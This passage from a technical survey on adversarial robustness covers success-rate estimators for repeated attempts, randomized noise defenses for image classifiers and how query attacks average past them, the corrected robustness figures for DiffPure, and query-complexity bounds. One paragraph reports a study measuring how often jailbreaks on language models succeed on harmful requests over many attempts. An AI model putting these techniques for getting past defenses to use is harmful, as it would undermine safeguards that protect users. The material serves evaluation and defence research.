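Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws that all failed. The formula gives the share of all groups of k draws that contain at least one success. Each group is a sample of k independent attempts, so the estimator is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many tests equals the true value 1 − (1 − s)^k. The estimator comes from the HumanEval benchmark for programs that write code, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

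An alternative is the plug-in formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which estimates s as c/n. For n = 20, c = 1 and k = 10, the unbiased estimator gives 50%, since a random 10 of the 20 draws include the single success half the time. The plug-in formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. The table shows both estimators for a candidate with s = 0.05, whose true success rate within ten attempts is 40%.

| Successes in 20 draws | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
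|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 76% | 65% |
| 3 | 6% | 89% | 80% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 96% or more | 89% or more |
| **Average** | | **40%** | **34%** |

With one success, the plug-in estimate happens to be right, but its average over all outcomes is 6 points too low. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also found in simulations that the plug-in estimate is biased. The plug-in estimate treats the k attempts as draws *with* replacement from the n recorded ones, so the same failure can count several times. Under the stricter criterion that all k attempts succeed, the unbiased estimator is C(c, k)/C(n, k), and the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k is too high on average.

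Even the unbiased estimate is very rough for a single image and is useful only when averaged over many. The tester has to apply the formula to each image before averaging, because pooling the successes first would overstate the rate.

Taking more draws per image makes the estimate steadier. For 100 images and k = 10, the draws can cause a standard error of at most 5.0 percentage points with n = 10, 3.3 with n = 20 and 2.2 with n = 40. The choice of images adds further error. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of how language models explore possible answers, uses a similar worst-case calculation to recommend between 2k and 4k draws.

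If n is smaller than k, no group of k draws exists, so the formula is undefined. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists in that case.

### Predicting more attempts than the tester made

A candidate that never succeeds in n draws may still have a success probability well above zero. If s is 1.5%, the chance of 200 failures in 200 draws is about 5%, so 200 failures cannot rule out that value at the 95% level. A candidate with s = 1.5% has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, yet after 200 failures both estimators above would give 0%, and the usual estimate of the standard error would also be zero.

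More generally, after n failures and no success, the 95% upper limit on success within k attempts is

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

To lower this limit to 5%, a tester needs about 58 failed draws for each attempt the attacker is allowed, or about 5,840 draws on one candidate when k = 100.

Testing more images doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a tester draws twice on each of a very large number of images, and finds no success on 82% of them, one success on 16% and two on 2%. Two quite different situations produce exactly these figures:

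- Half of the images have s = 0, and the other half have s = 0.2.
- About 98.8% of the images have s = 0.089, and the other 1.2% have s = 1.

Within 100 attempts, the attack succeeds on 50% of images in the first case and on nearly all images in the second. Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general result in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n draws per item, the tester can learn only the averages of s, s² and so on up to sⁿ from the counts. Except in special cases, these averages do not determine the rate of success within more than n attempts, no matter how many items the tester adds.

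Singh and Singh measured the resulting uncertainty on public data from Llama 3 language models, which had answered each of 127 to 140 mathematics or programming problems 10,000 times. A success here is a correct answer, but the statistics are the same as for attacks. The table shows what one could learn from 16 draws per problem about success within 1,000 attempts, even with an unlimited number of similar problems.

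| Problems and model size | Possible success rates from 16 draws | Rate calculated from 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 8 billion parameters | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Competition mathematics, 70 billion | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.9% |
| School mathematics, 70 billion | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Programming contests, 70 billion | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

Singh and Singh express the uncertainty as the ratio of the highest possible failure rate to the lowest. This ratio is over 2,600 in the second row and only 1.5 in the last, but the last row has by far the widest range in percentage points. The range in points is more useful for judging an attack's success rate, while the ratio is more useful for judging the share of images that resist it.

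With 64 draws instead of 16, all four ranges shrink to 0.2 points or less, but they leave out the sampling error from having only about 130 problems. Singh and Singh also give a cruder range that includes this error. Let a and b be the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of images without a success in n draws. For k ≥ n, the share without a success in k attempts lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least 95% confidence. If 80 of 100 images show no success in ten draws, the interval is 71% to 87%, so the success rate within 20 attempts could be anywhere from 13% to 50%. For 1,000 attempts, the upper end is practically 100%.

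Narrower predictions require an assumption about how s varies between images. Two recent methods assume that s follows a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They then choose the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. A small α means that many images have an s close to zero. If k is large, the share of images on which all k attempts fail is roughly proportional to k^(−α), so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by about 10^(−α).

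*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* combines this rule with the rate measured at n attempts:

success within k = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/k)^α.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.4. The predicted rate within 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4 = 84%. The study tested this method on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of jailbreak, language model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. The plug-in formula had an average error of 12.04 points. The true rate was above 72% in all twelve combinations, so the results provide little evidence about attacks that rarely succeed even within 1,000 attempts, which are the ones a well-defended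 system would face.

Kazdan and colleagues fit the same kind of curve but distribute the draws differently. Each new draw goes to the item with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the item with the fewest draws. This spends fewer draws on easy items, because knowing whether an item has s = 0.25 or s = 0.75 helps little in predicting the result of 1,000 attempts, when both will almost certainly succeed. In tests against 10,000 draws per item on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, their method's predictions came closest to the measured rates. An older method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

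The beta curve can also predict poorly. On the school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh fitted it to 64 draws per problem, and it predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The figure from 10,000 draws was about 0.2%, some 200 times higher. One problem had a success probability of 0.13%, while every other was above 20%, and a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for the exception. The error in the success rate is only 0.2 percentage points, which is compatible with the small errors in the jailbreak study, but it matters if the question is whether any image resists the attack.

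### What a report should state

A tester can avoid most of these errors by fixing the candidates before scoring them and keeping the count for each image. The report should then state:

1. **Images.** How many there were, how the tester chose them, and whether the rate includes images that the classifier mislabels unaltered or for which the attack found no candidate.
2. **Limits.** The perturbation limit ε and its distance measure, the query budget Q and what each answer contained, and the submission limit N.
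3. **Random numbers.** Whether the classifier draws them for each answer, for each installation or from the input, and how many seeds the test covered.
4. **Criterion.** Single draw, majority, success within k attempts or another rule, with the value of k.
5. **Scoring.** The number of fresh draws per candidate, and confirmation that none of them helped to select it.
6. **Error.** A 95% interval, and whether it covers only new draws on the same images or new images as well.
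7. **Baseline.** The result of the same scoring on the unaltered images.
8. **Predictions.** Any rate for more attempts than the tester made per image, listed separately from the measured rates, with the assumed distribution and a range.
9. **Data.** The number of draws n and successes c for each image, from which a reader can calculate the other rates.

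## Experiments with randomised classifiers under attack

Sharad and colleagues tested their own noise defence against an attacker who prepared images without knowing about the defence and another who had its complete code. Other groups have since run attacks that use the randomised classifier's outputs, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts to the noise.

### Noise against prepared images

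The defence adds a separate random number between −δ and +δ to each colour channel of every pixel. It then passes the image through a *squeezer*, a fixed operation that discards detail. Sharad and colleagues tried three squeezers: rounding colours to fewer bits, median smoothing (which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window) and non-local means (which averages similar patches from a wider area).

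The experiments used 100 adversarial images from each attack, with nine attacks on ImageNet, ten on MNIST and eleven on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the network but not the squeezer or the noise. The table shows the share of correct labels, which for the adversarial images is an average over 200 runs. The noise limit δ was 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

| Images and squeezer | Adversarial, no noise | Adversarial, with noise | Normal, no noise | Normal, with noise |
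|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5-bit colour | 30.56% | 67.97% | 69.40% | 63.00% |
| ImageNet, no squeezer | 2.78% | 67.82% | 69.70% | 64.00% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 68.11% | 66.46% | 65.40% | 57.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit colour | 20.55% | 49.19% | 94.55% | 85.03% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 53.00% | 60.58% | 91.18% | 90.90% |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 48.10% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 97.54% |

On ImageNet with 5-bit colour, adding noise more than doubled accuracy on adversarial images but lowered accuracy on normal ones by 6.4 points. Noise alone reached 67.82%, so the rounding added almost nothing to it. Randomness was not necessary for this result, since median smoothing without noise was slightly more accurate than noisy 5-bit colour on both kinds of image. Adding noise to median smoothing lowered both accuracies.

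The noisy classifier is more accurate on adversarial ImageNet images than on normal ones. This is probably because the attacks started from images that the network labelled correctly, while the normal images include some that it mislabels even without an attack.

On MNIST with median smoothing, noise helped the attacker on average. It lowered accuracy from 70% to 51% against one attack designed by Carlini and Wagner, but raised it from 16% to 26% against BIM, which takes many small steps along the gradient. Noise can help the attacker because it sometimes lets a failing candidate adversarial example succeed, and this effect can be larger than that of making working candidates sometimes fail.

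Noise most easily undoes candidates that barely cross the boundary between two labels. On ImageNet, a defence combining 5-bit colour and noise had about 80% accuracy against a Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest sufficient L2 change, but only 35% against FGSM, which changes the image in one large step. An attacker who expected noise would push candidates further past the boundary, so testing with candidates prepared for an undefended network probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

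All these figures are single-draw rates. An accuracy of 67.97% means the average success probability s was 32%. With that average, the majority success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 64%, and the rate of success within ten attempts could be anywhere from 32% to 98%. The 200 runs per candidate are enough to calculate both, but Sharad and colleagues mainly report the averages.

They also simplified one of the rival defences, region-based classification, by classifying a single noisy copy instead of taking a vote over 10,000. The effect of this change depends on the criterion. They argue that averaging over 100 images gives the same result, but this does not hold in general, because a vote pushes each candidate's success probability towards 0 or 1.

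### White-box attacks and averaged gradients

A white-box attacker improves a candidate by following the gradient of a loss, a number that falls as the classifier comes closer to the wanted label. Two features of the noise defence get in the way. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and random noise changes the gradient on each run. *Backward-pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) deals with rounding by substituting a smooth function for it when the program computes the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT), described earlier, deals with the noise by averaging:

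(1/m) × Σ ∇L(x′, rⱼ),

where L is the loss, ∇ its gradient with respect to the candidate x′, and r₁ to r_m are m sets of random numbers that the attacker draws in a private copy of the classifier. These draws cost computing time but no queries.

Sharad and colleagues ran EOT against random cropping, BPDA against the single-copy version of region-based classification, and the two combined against their own defence with rounding. They used 100 ImageNet images, each with a random target label. The table shows roughly how many iterations the attack needed before the classifier gave the target label an average probability of 0.6.

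| Defence | Iterations |
|---|---|
| Random cropping | 20, 35 or 50, depending on the crop size |
| One noisy copy | 35 for δ = 0.1, 100 for δ = 0.2 |
| Noise and rounding | 45 for δ = 0.1, 140 for δ = 0.2 |

The attacks defeated all three defences, since the target probability kept rising towards 1. Against classifiers without randomness, the attacks reached a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. Randomness also forced larger changes to the image. High-confidence candidates needed a normalised L2 distance above 0.035 at δ = 0.2, compared with less than 0.02 for the deterministic defences.

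Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be enough protection where attackers have little time or can make only small changes. The argument about time is weak for an attacker with a private copy, who can run 140 iterations before contacting the service. The argument about small changes is better, because a strict ε could exclude some of the larger ones. The experiment does not show how many, because the target probability is the classifier's average confidence, not a success rate.

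None of the reported attacks uses answers from the Classify oracle that EV-CSA provides. The prepared images were finished before they were tested against the defence, and the white-box attacker does not need the oracle. The experiments therefore cover an attacker with no queries and an attacker with full knowledge, but not one who has to learn about the defence by querying it.

### How noise spoils a query attack

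A score-based attacker without the code has to estimate the gradient from differences between answers. Let f be the margin, the true label's lead in score. The attacker picks a random direction u and a small step size μ, queries x and x + μu, and computes the *finite difference*

[f(x + μu) − f(x)]/μ.

A negative value means that the margin falls in this direction. If the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to each pixel of every query, the attacker instead obtains

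[f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)]/μ,

where v₁ and v₂ are independent draws. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that the damage to the attack depends on the ratio ν/μ. This is easiest to see if f is roughly linear near x, with gradient g. The numerator is then

μ(g·u) + ν g·(v₁ − v₂).

The first term is the change the attacker wants to measure, and the second is noise. If u is also Gaussian, the two terms have standard deviations μ|g| and √2 ν|g|. Both are proportional to the steepness |g|, so a steeper slope doesn't help the attacker.

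The attacker can repeat each query m times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise by m. In the linear approximation, the attacker then gets the sign of the change wrong with probability

(1/π) × arctan(√2 ν/(μ√m)).

| ν/μ | One query per point | Five repeats | Ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 13% |
| 20 | 49% | 47% | 46% |

At a ratio of 20, each comparison is almost a coin toss, and ten repeats barely change that.

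Averaging takes many queries even when it works. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to CIFAR-10 images and found that the margin varied with a standard deviation of 0.04. If a step lowers the true margin by 0.01, a single noisy comparison is wrong 43% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the attacker must query each point about 87 times. With 10,000 queries, the attacker can then make 57 comparisons instead of 5,000.

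Noise disturbs label-based attacks in a different way, because they work close to the boundary between two labels, where a tiny shift changes the answer. Byun and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 changed the label of a CIFAR-10 image about 2% of the time for unaltered images and 25% of the time, on average, for images sent by four label-based attacks. With noise of 0.001, the figures were 0.2% and 22%. The noise therefore affects ordinary customers far less than attackers.

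### The first results and an objection

Byun and colleagues tested six attacks on 250 ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet-50 labelled correctly. The L2 limit was 5, and the query budget was 20,000. The table shows the success rates.

| Attack | Answers used | No noise | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
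| GeoDA | Labels | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| SimBA | Scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit-TD | Scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| **Average** | | **87.9%** | **29.5%** | **10.0%** |

Noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy on normal images only from 76.13% to 75.47%. This is a good result for one added line of code, but the attacks in the table were not designed for noisy answers.

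Qin and colleagues argued a few months later that earlier work had overestimated the effect of small noise, because an attacker who suspects noise can take larger steps. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-estimating attack NES almost never failed when its step size μ matched the noise level ν at 0.01. Steps can also be too large, because a finite difference over a long distance estimates the local gradient poorly. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

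Both papers tested the SimBA attack on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with an L2 limit of 5 and 10,000 queries, so their results are fairly comparable. Without noise, the attack succeeded on 74.4% of images in one paper and 71.9% in the other. Byun and colleagues report 9.2% success with noise of 0.01. Qin and colleagues tuned the attack's step size and number of repeats, and report 38.8% with twice as much noise. The networks and images were not identical, but the tuning probably explains most of the difference. Under an L∞ limit of 0.05, the tuned Square Attack still succeeded on about 90% of images.

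The success criterion may bias such figures in the opposite direction. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the margin is below zero. If that margin comes from a noisy answer, one lucky draw is enough for the attack to count as successful, even though the same candidate may fail on the next draw.

Noise works better when combined with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues report that the Square Attack on ImageNet had a success rate of 84% against an adversarially trained network and 61% after they added noise of 0.05. The natural error rate affects such results. Byun and colleagues tested a classifier with both defences against Subspace Attack, which uses gradients from substitute models. The attack's success rate was 42.4%, but fell to 16.4% when they excluded images misclassified at the start. About 31% of the images were therefore wrong before the attack began, by the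 conversion formula given earlier. Noise alone did not stop this attack, which gets part of its information without queries.

### When repeating queries pays

With a fixed budget, m repeats leave the attacker with only 1/m as many different inputs. Byun and colleagues tested this trade-off with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 under noise of 0.01. The attacker sent each input m times and used the most common label. Rearranged by total budget, their success rates are

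| Total queries | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | | |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | | | 46.6% |

Repeats lower the attack's success rate at 10,000 queries but raise it at 100,000 and above. Without repeats, the success curve is almost flat after 50,000 queries, so a tester who only increased the budget would conclude that the defence had stopped the attack. Byun and colleagues emphasise the small budgets and conclude that averaging has limited use. The table supports the opposite conclusion for an attacker who can make 200,000 queries, although the 46.6% success rate is still far below the 89.2% that HopSkipJump reached within 10,000 queries without the noise.

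A second, less convincing argument against averaging is that even the exact average of f over all noise can differ from f at the noiseless input. The example given is the sum of the squared pixel values, f(x) = x·x. Noise raises its average by dσ², where d is the number of pixel values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is about 15 for a typical ImageNet input with σ = 0.01. But the shift is the same at every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another. More generally, the right target for an attacker who wants to fool the noisy classifier is that classifier's average behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to recover the noiseless one.

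Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with score-based attacks. The noise was 0.02 and the total budget stayed at 10,000 queries. These are the success rates on ImageNet:

| Attack | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 64.7% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| SignHunter | 46.8% | 54.4% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 39.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| ECO | 33.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| NES | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.9% |
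| ZO-signSGD | 17.5% | 15.8% | 13.9% |
| SimBA | 10.9% | 12.2% | 13.1% |

Averaging helped the Square Attack most and made NES, ZO-signSGD and ECO slightly worse. When the budget also grew with m, NES improved, but only from 23.8% to 30.9% with 100,000 queries. Qin and colleagues suggest that NES and ZO-signSGD lose more from fewer iterations than they gain from less noisy answers.

The way each attack uses its answers offers a further explanation. The Square Attack accepts or rejects a change after one comparison, so a wrong answer leads directly to a wrong move. NES averages over many random directions before it moves. With B comparisons divided among B/m directions, the squared error of such an estimate is roughly proportional to

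(m|g|² + σ²)/B,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in one finite difference. The noise term is the same for every m, because the estimate averages over B noisy comparisons either way. The first term, the error from trying only some directions, grows with m. An attacker who estimates a gradient in this way should therefore try a new direction instead of repeating an old one.

The defender can also accidentally average out the noise for the attacker. Qin and colleagues point out that a classifier that votes over many noisy copies of an input gives steadier answers, which may help an attacker estimate gradients. If it returns the average score over 100 copies, each answer has a hundredth of the noise variance of an answer from one copy but still counts as a single query.

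### Noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues added the noise to the network's hidden layers instead of the image. Their analysis gives an arctangent like the one above, but with an extra factor equal to the steepness of the attacker's loss at the noisy layer divided by its steepness at the input. Noise disturbs the attacker more in layers where this ratio is high. In their measurements, the ratio also rose as a candidate moved towards a wrong label, so the noise becomes more disruptive during the attack.

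The experiments used 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. For a fair comparison, the two kinds of noise were set to levels that lowered accuracy on unaltered images by similar amounts. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after 10,000 queries of the Square Attack, with noise that lowered accuracy on unaltered images by roughly 2 points.

| Network | No noise | Noise in the image | Noise in the layers |
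|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ViT | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| DeiT | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Moving the noise from the image into the layers gains 2 to 4 points here, while the choice of network makes a difference of more than 40 points. Against SignFlip, a label-based attack, noise in the image was the better defence on both CIFAR-10 networks tested. On VGG19, accuracy was 86.0% with noise in the image and 76.5% with noise in the layers.

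These figures are for attackers who do not average. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the Square Attack with repeated queries, on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10:

| Total queries | Repeats | Accuracy, noise in the image | Accuracy, noise in the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 42.0% | 45.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 34.8% | 40.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 13.3% | 21.1% |

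Repeating queries helps the attacker here even at 1,000 queries. In another test with slightly different noise levels, accuracy after 10,000 queries without repeats was 48.8% and 52.8%, barely lower than the first-row figures for 1,000 queries. Most of the apparent protection against a large budget therefore disappears when the attacker sends each query ten times. Some protection remains, since the undefended network's accuracy was 0.1% after 10,000 queries.

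Adversarial training adds to the effect of noise in the layers, as it does with noise in the image. On a smaller network for CIFAR-10, accuracy under the Square Attack after 1,000 queries was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with noise in the layers and 77.8% with both. Given the previous table, the 77.8% figure needs to be tested with repeated queries and a larger budget before anyone relies on it.

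### The correction of DiffPure's robustness

Attacks that are too weak have also distorted white-box results, most clearly for *diffusion-based purification*, which adds noise to an input and relies on a diffusion model to remove that noise along with the attacker's changes. Nie and co-authors published DiffPure, a defence of this kind, in 2022. A 2024 re-evaluation lists a robust accuracy of 71.29% under their attack method on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

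The gradient is difficult to compute because DiffPure runs a large network many times in a row. An exact gradient requires the intermediate results of every run, which may not fit into memory. The designers used the *adjoint method*, which avoids storing these results by solving an equation numerically, but numerical errors can then lead the attack in poor directions.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the full process with a shorter one for the gradient calculation only. The shorter process removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so its exact gradient can be computed within the available memory. They combined this gradient with EOT and *projected gradient descent* (PGD), an attack that repeatedly takes small steps along the gradient and moves back within the permitted distance ε whenever a step exceeds it. The table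 shows how far robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell when the attack used better gradients.

| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy | Accuracy with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, which guides the purification by the input | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP, a related method | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which does not use diffusion | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

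DiffPure's accuracy also depended on the attack. It was 63.60% under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that many researchers treat as the standard test, and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for testing purifiers, with exact gradients of the whole process if memory allows.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, computed the full gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the others. They ran 200 PGD steps with 20 random draws per step, or 4,000 purifier runs per image, and DiffPure's accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, so more computing time no longer strengthened this attack, though a different attack might still do better.

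It is unclear how much the 2024 attack improved on the 2023 one. Li and colleagues list 51.13% for Lee and Kim's method, which suggests a gain of more than 5 points, but Lee and Kim themselves reported 46.84%, only 1 point higher than the new result. Both papers used 512 test images, so the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 2 points. The fall from above 70% to about 46% is far too large to be due to chance.

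If Lucas and colleagues used a comparable perturbation limit, their robust accuracies for DiffPure, with or without a fixed seed, are far higher than those measured under the later attacks. If so, the advantage of fresh random numbers could be quite different under a stronger attack.

DiffPure draws random numbers when it adds noise and again when it removes it. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on what the second set of draws contributes. Leaving it out lowered robust accuracy by less than 5 points, from 45.83% to 41.21%, and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 90.49% to 93.50%.

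The ADBM defence retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack was 47.7% at the L∞ limit, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure in the same test and 70.7% for the best adversarially trained classifier. Purification did better against attacks that the adversarial training had not covered. With an L2 limit of 1, ADBM kept 63.3% accuracy and the adversarially trained classifier 29.0%. ADBM's designers reported these figures, just as DiffPure's designers reported the first figures for DiffPure.

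By 2025, researchers accepted that the early estimates were too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* describes these defences as still particularly hard to evaluate because they are internally random and computing full gradients is demanding.

Attackers limited to queries have done much worse against purifiers. Li and colleagues tested three query attacks on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with perturbations limited to an L∞ norm of 8/255.

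| Classifier | No attack | RayS | Square Attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.11% | 16.89% | 9.08% | 13.48% |
| Adversarially trained (best of three) | 95.56% | 75.16% | 67.23% | 80.39% |
| DiffPure | 93.93% | 92.97% | 92.15% | 92.19% |
| ADBM | 93.49% | 93.16% | 93.32% | 93.49% |

RayS and the Square Attack each had 5,000 search steps, and SPSA estimated gradients from 128 random samples in each of 40 steps. None of them lowered a purifier's accuracy by more than 2 points. But the attackers did not know that a purifier was present, so they had no reason to average over repeated queries. The comparison with noise in the network suggests that the test also needed a Square Attack that sends every input ten times, with ten times the query budget.

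## What can be proved about attackers with few queries

A measured success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, as the correction of DiffPure's robustness showed.

Attacks can fail even when adversarial examples exist. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) reports a test of a query-only random search and two gradient attacks on a quantum classifier. None of the three found an adversarial example for any of the 20 inputs, although a mathematical bound implies that one exists within a limited distance of each input.

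A proof about query-limited attackers would show that any attack using at most Q queries, including one nobody has invented yet, has a success rate of at most b. The guarantees for noisy classifiers described earlier are stronger in one respect, because they hold for any number of queries. But a proof for limited queries could also apply to a classifier that has many adversarial examples, if finding them takes more than Q queries.

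### The query complexity of an attack

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one who knows the classifier completely. Their setting works as follows:

1. An algorithm trains a classifier with two labels on m random examples.
2. The attacker makes up to q queries, sees a label each time, and may choose each query in light of the earlier answers.
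3. The attacker commits to a *perturbation*, a rule that assigns every possible image an altered version within ε.
4. The score is the share of images for which the altered version gets a wrong label.

The *query complexity* is the smallest number of queries q that lets some attacker reach at least half of the best possible white-box score, with a probability of at least 99% over the random training set. For example, if the best white-box attacker could fool the classifier on 40% of images, the query-limited attacker has to fool it on at least 20%.

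The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution of images, their true labels and the training algorithm. Only the training set and any random numbers used in training are secret. If the attacker knew these too, they could train an exact copy of the classifier and would need no queries.

The definition is modeled on attacks that query a classifier, train a substitute on the answers and then attack the substitute. The query budget therefore covers all images together, whereas most benchmarks allow a separate budget for each image. The definition allows randomness only during training, so it does not cover a classifier that adds new noise to each answer.

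A high query complexity is not the same as security. A classifier without errors or adversarial examples has a query complexity of zero, because the attacker's target is half of zero, which takes no queries to reach. Since the definition requires 99% reliability, an attacker with too few queries to meet that requirement might still reach the target for 98% of training sets. A more general version of the definition lets the tester choose both the fraction and the reliability.

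### Why an unpredictable boundary helps

Let P be the largest probability, over training sets, with which any single fixed perturbation reaches the required score. An attacker who makes q queries with two possible answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can end up with at most 2^q different perturbations. Each of these works for at most a share P of the training sets. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most 2^q × P, and an attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ needs

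q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

Głuch and Urbanke derive this bound from *entropy*, which measures how many yes-or-no questions it takes on average to identify a random outcome. If the training data could have produced many decision boundaries, and each requires a different perturbation, the attacker needs many queries to find out which boundary the classifier has.

Suppose the training set determines which one of 1,024 equally likely perturbations works. P is then 1/1,024, and by the bound, an attacker who wants to succeed 99% of the time needs at least ten queries. If each query can test only one perturbation, the attacker needs more than 1,000. The bound is much lower because it assumes that every answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

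The bound also depends on how many cases each answer can distinguish. With 1,000 labels, an answer can distinguish 1,000 cases instead of two, so the same argument gives a minimum number of queries only about a tenth as large. Scores can distinguish far more cases.

Unpredictable boundaries don't help if one perturbation works against most of them. The BIA attack described earlier made ResNet-50 mislabel 95.56% of altered photographs without querying it, which is more than half of what any attacker could achieve. If the attack does equally well against networks trained on other samples of photographs, P is close to 1 and the query complexity is zero.

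### Two parallel lines

The simplest example that Głuch and Urbanke analyse has two classes of points in a plane. Each class lies on a horizontal segment of length m, and the segments are a distance z apart. The training set contains about 2m random points, so neighbouring points on a segment are one unit apart on average. The classifier uses the *nearest-neighbour* rule, which gives every point the label of the closest training point. The attacker may move a point by z/10.

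Suppose z = 3 and two neighbouring training points on the upper segment are 5.6 apart. A point midway between them is 2.8 from the nearest upper training points and at least 3 from any lower one, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the attacker moves it down by 0.3, it is 2.82 from those upper points but only 2.7 from a training point directly below, so the classifier labels it incorrectly.

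This works in the middle of any gap longer than about 1.79z, or 5.37 here, if a training point lies almost directly below. About one gap in 200 is that long. The gaps occur at random places, and finding one doesn't help locate the others. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries an attacker needs to come close to the white-box score grows at least in proportion to m.

In the proof, "close" always means more than three quarters of the white-box score, so the theorem does not rule out that an attacker reaches half of that score without any queries. An attacker who makes no queries can move every point straight towards the other segment. A white-box attacker does better by also moving points sideways into the nearest gap, and the theorem concerns this additional gain. The proof also requires z to be larger than some unspecified constant, and the share of vulnerable points falls exponentially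 as z grows. At z = 5, the no-query attack succeeds on only about 0.01% of points.

Another training method can give a very different query complexity on the same data. If the classifier separates the segments with a straight line, the attacker can find two points on that line by repeated halving and then knows the whole boundary, however large m is. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, would put it almost exactly in the middle. Moving a point by z/10 then never changes its label, so the safest of these three classifiers has the lowest query complexity, zero.

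### Spheres and accurate classifiers

In a second example, with more dimensions, the two classes lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in d dimensions, and the classifier's errors form a single cap that covers 1% of one sphere and points in a random direction. With d = 500, a white-box attacker who may move each point by only about 0.10 can bring half of that sphere into the cap. An attacker who doesn't know where the cap is can query random points on the spheres, average the misclassified ones to estimate the cap's direction, and move every point that way. Głuch and Urbanke show that a number of queries proportional to d is enough to reach half the white-box score, and that coming close to the full score takes at least a number proportional to d.

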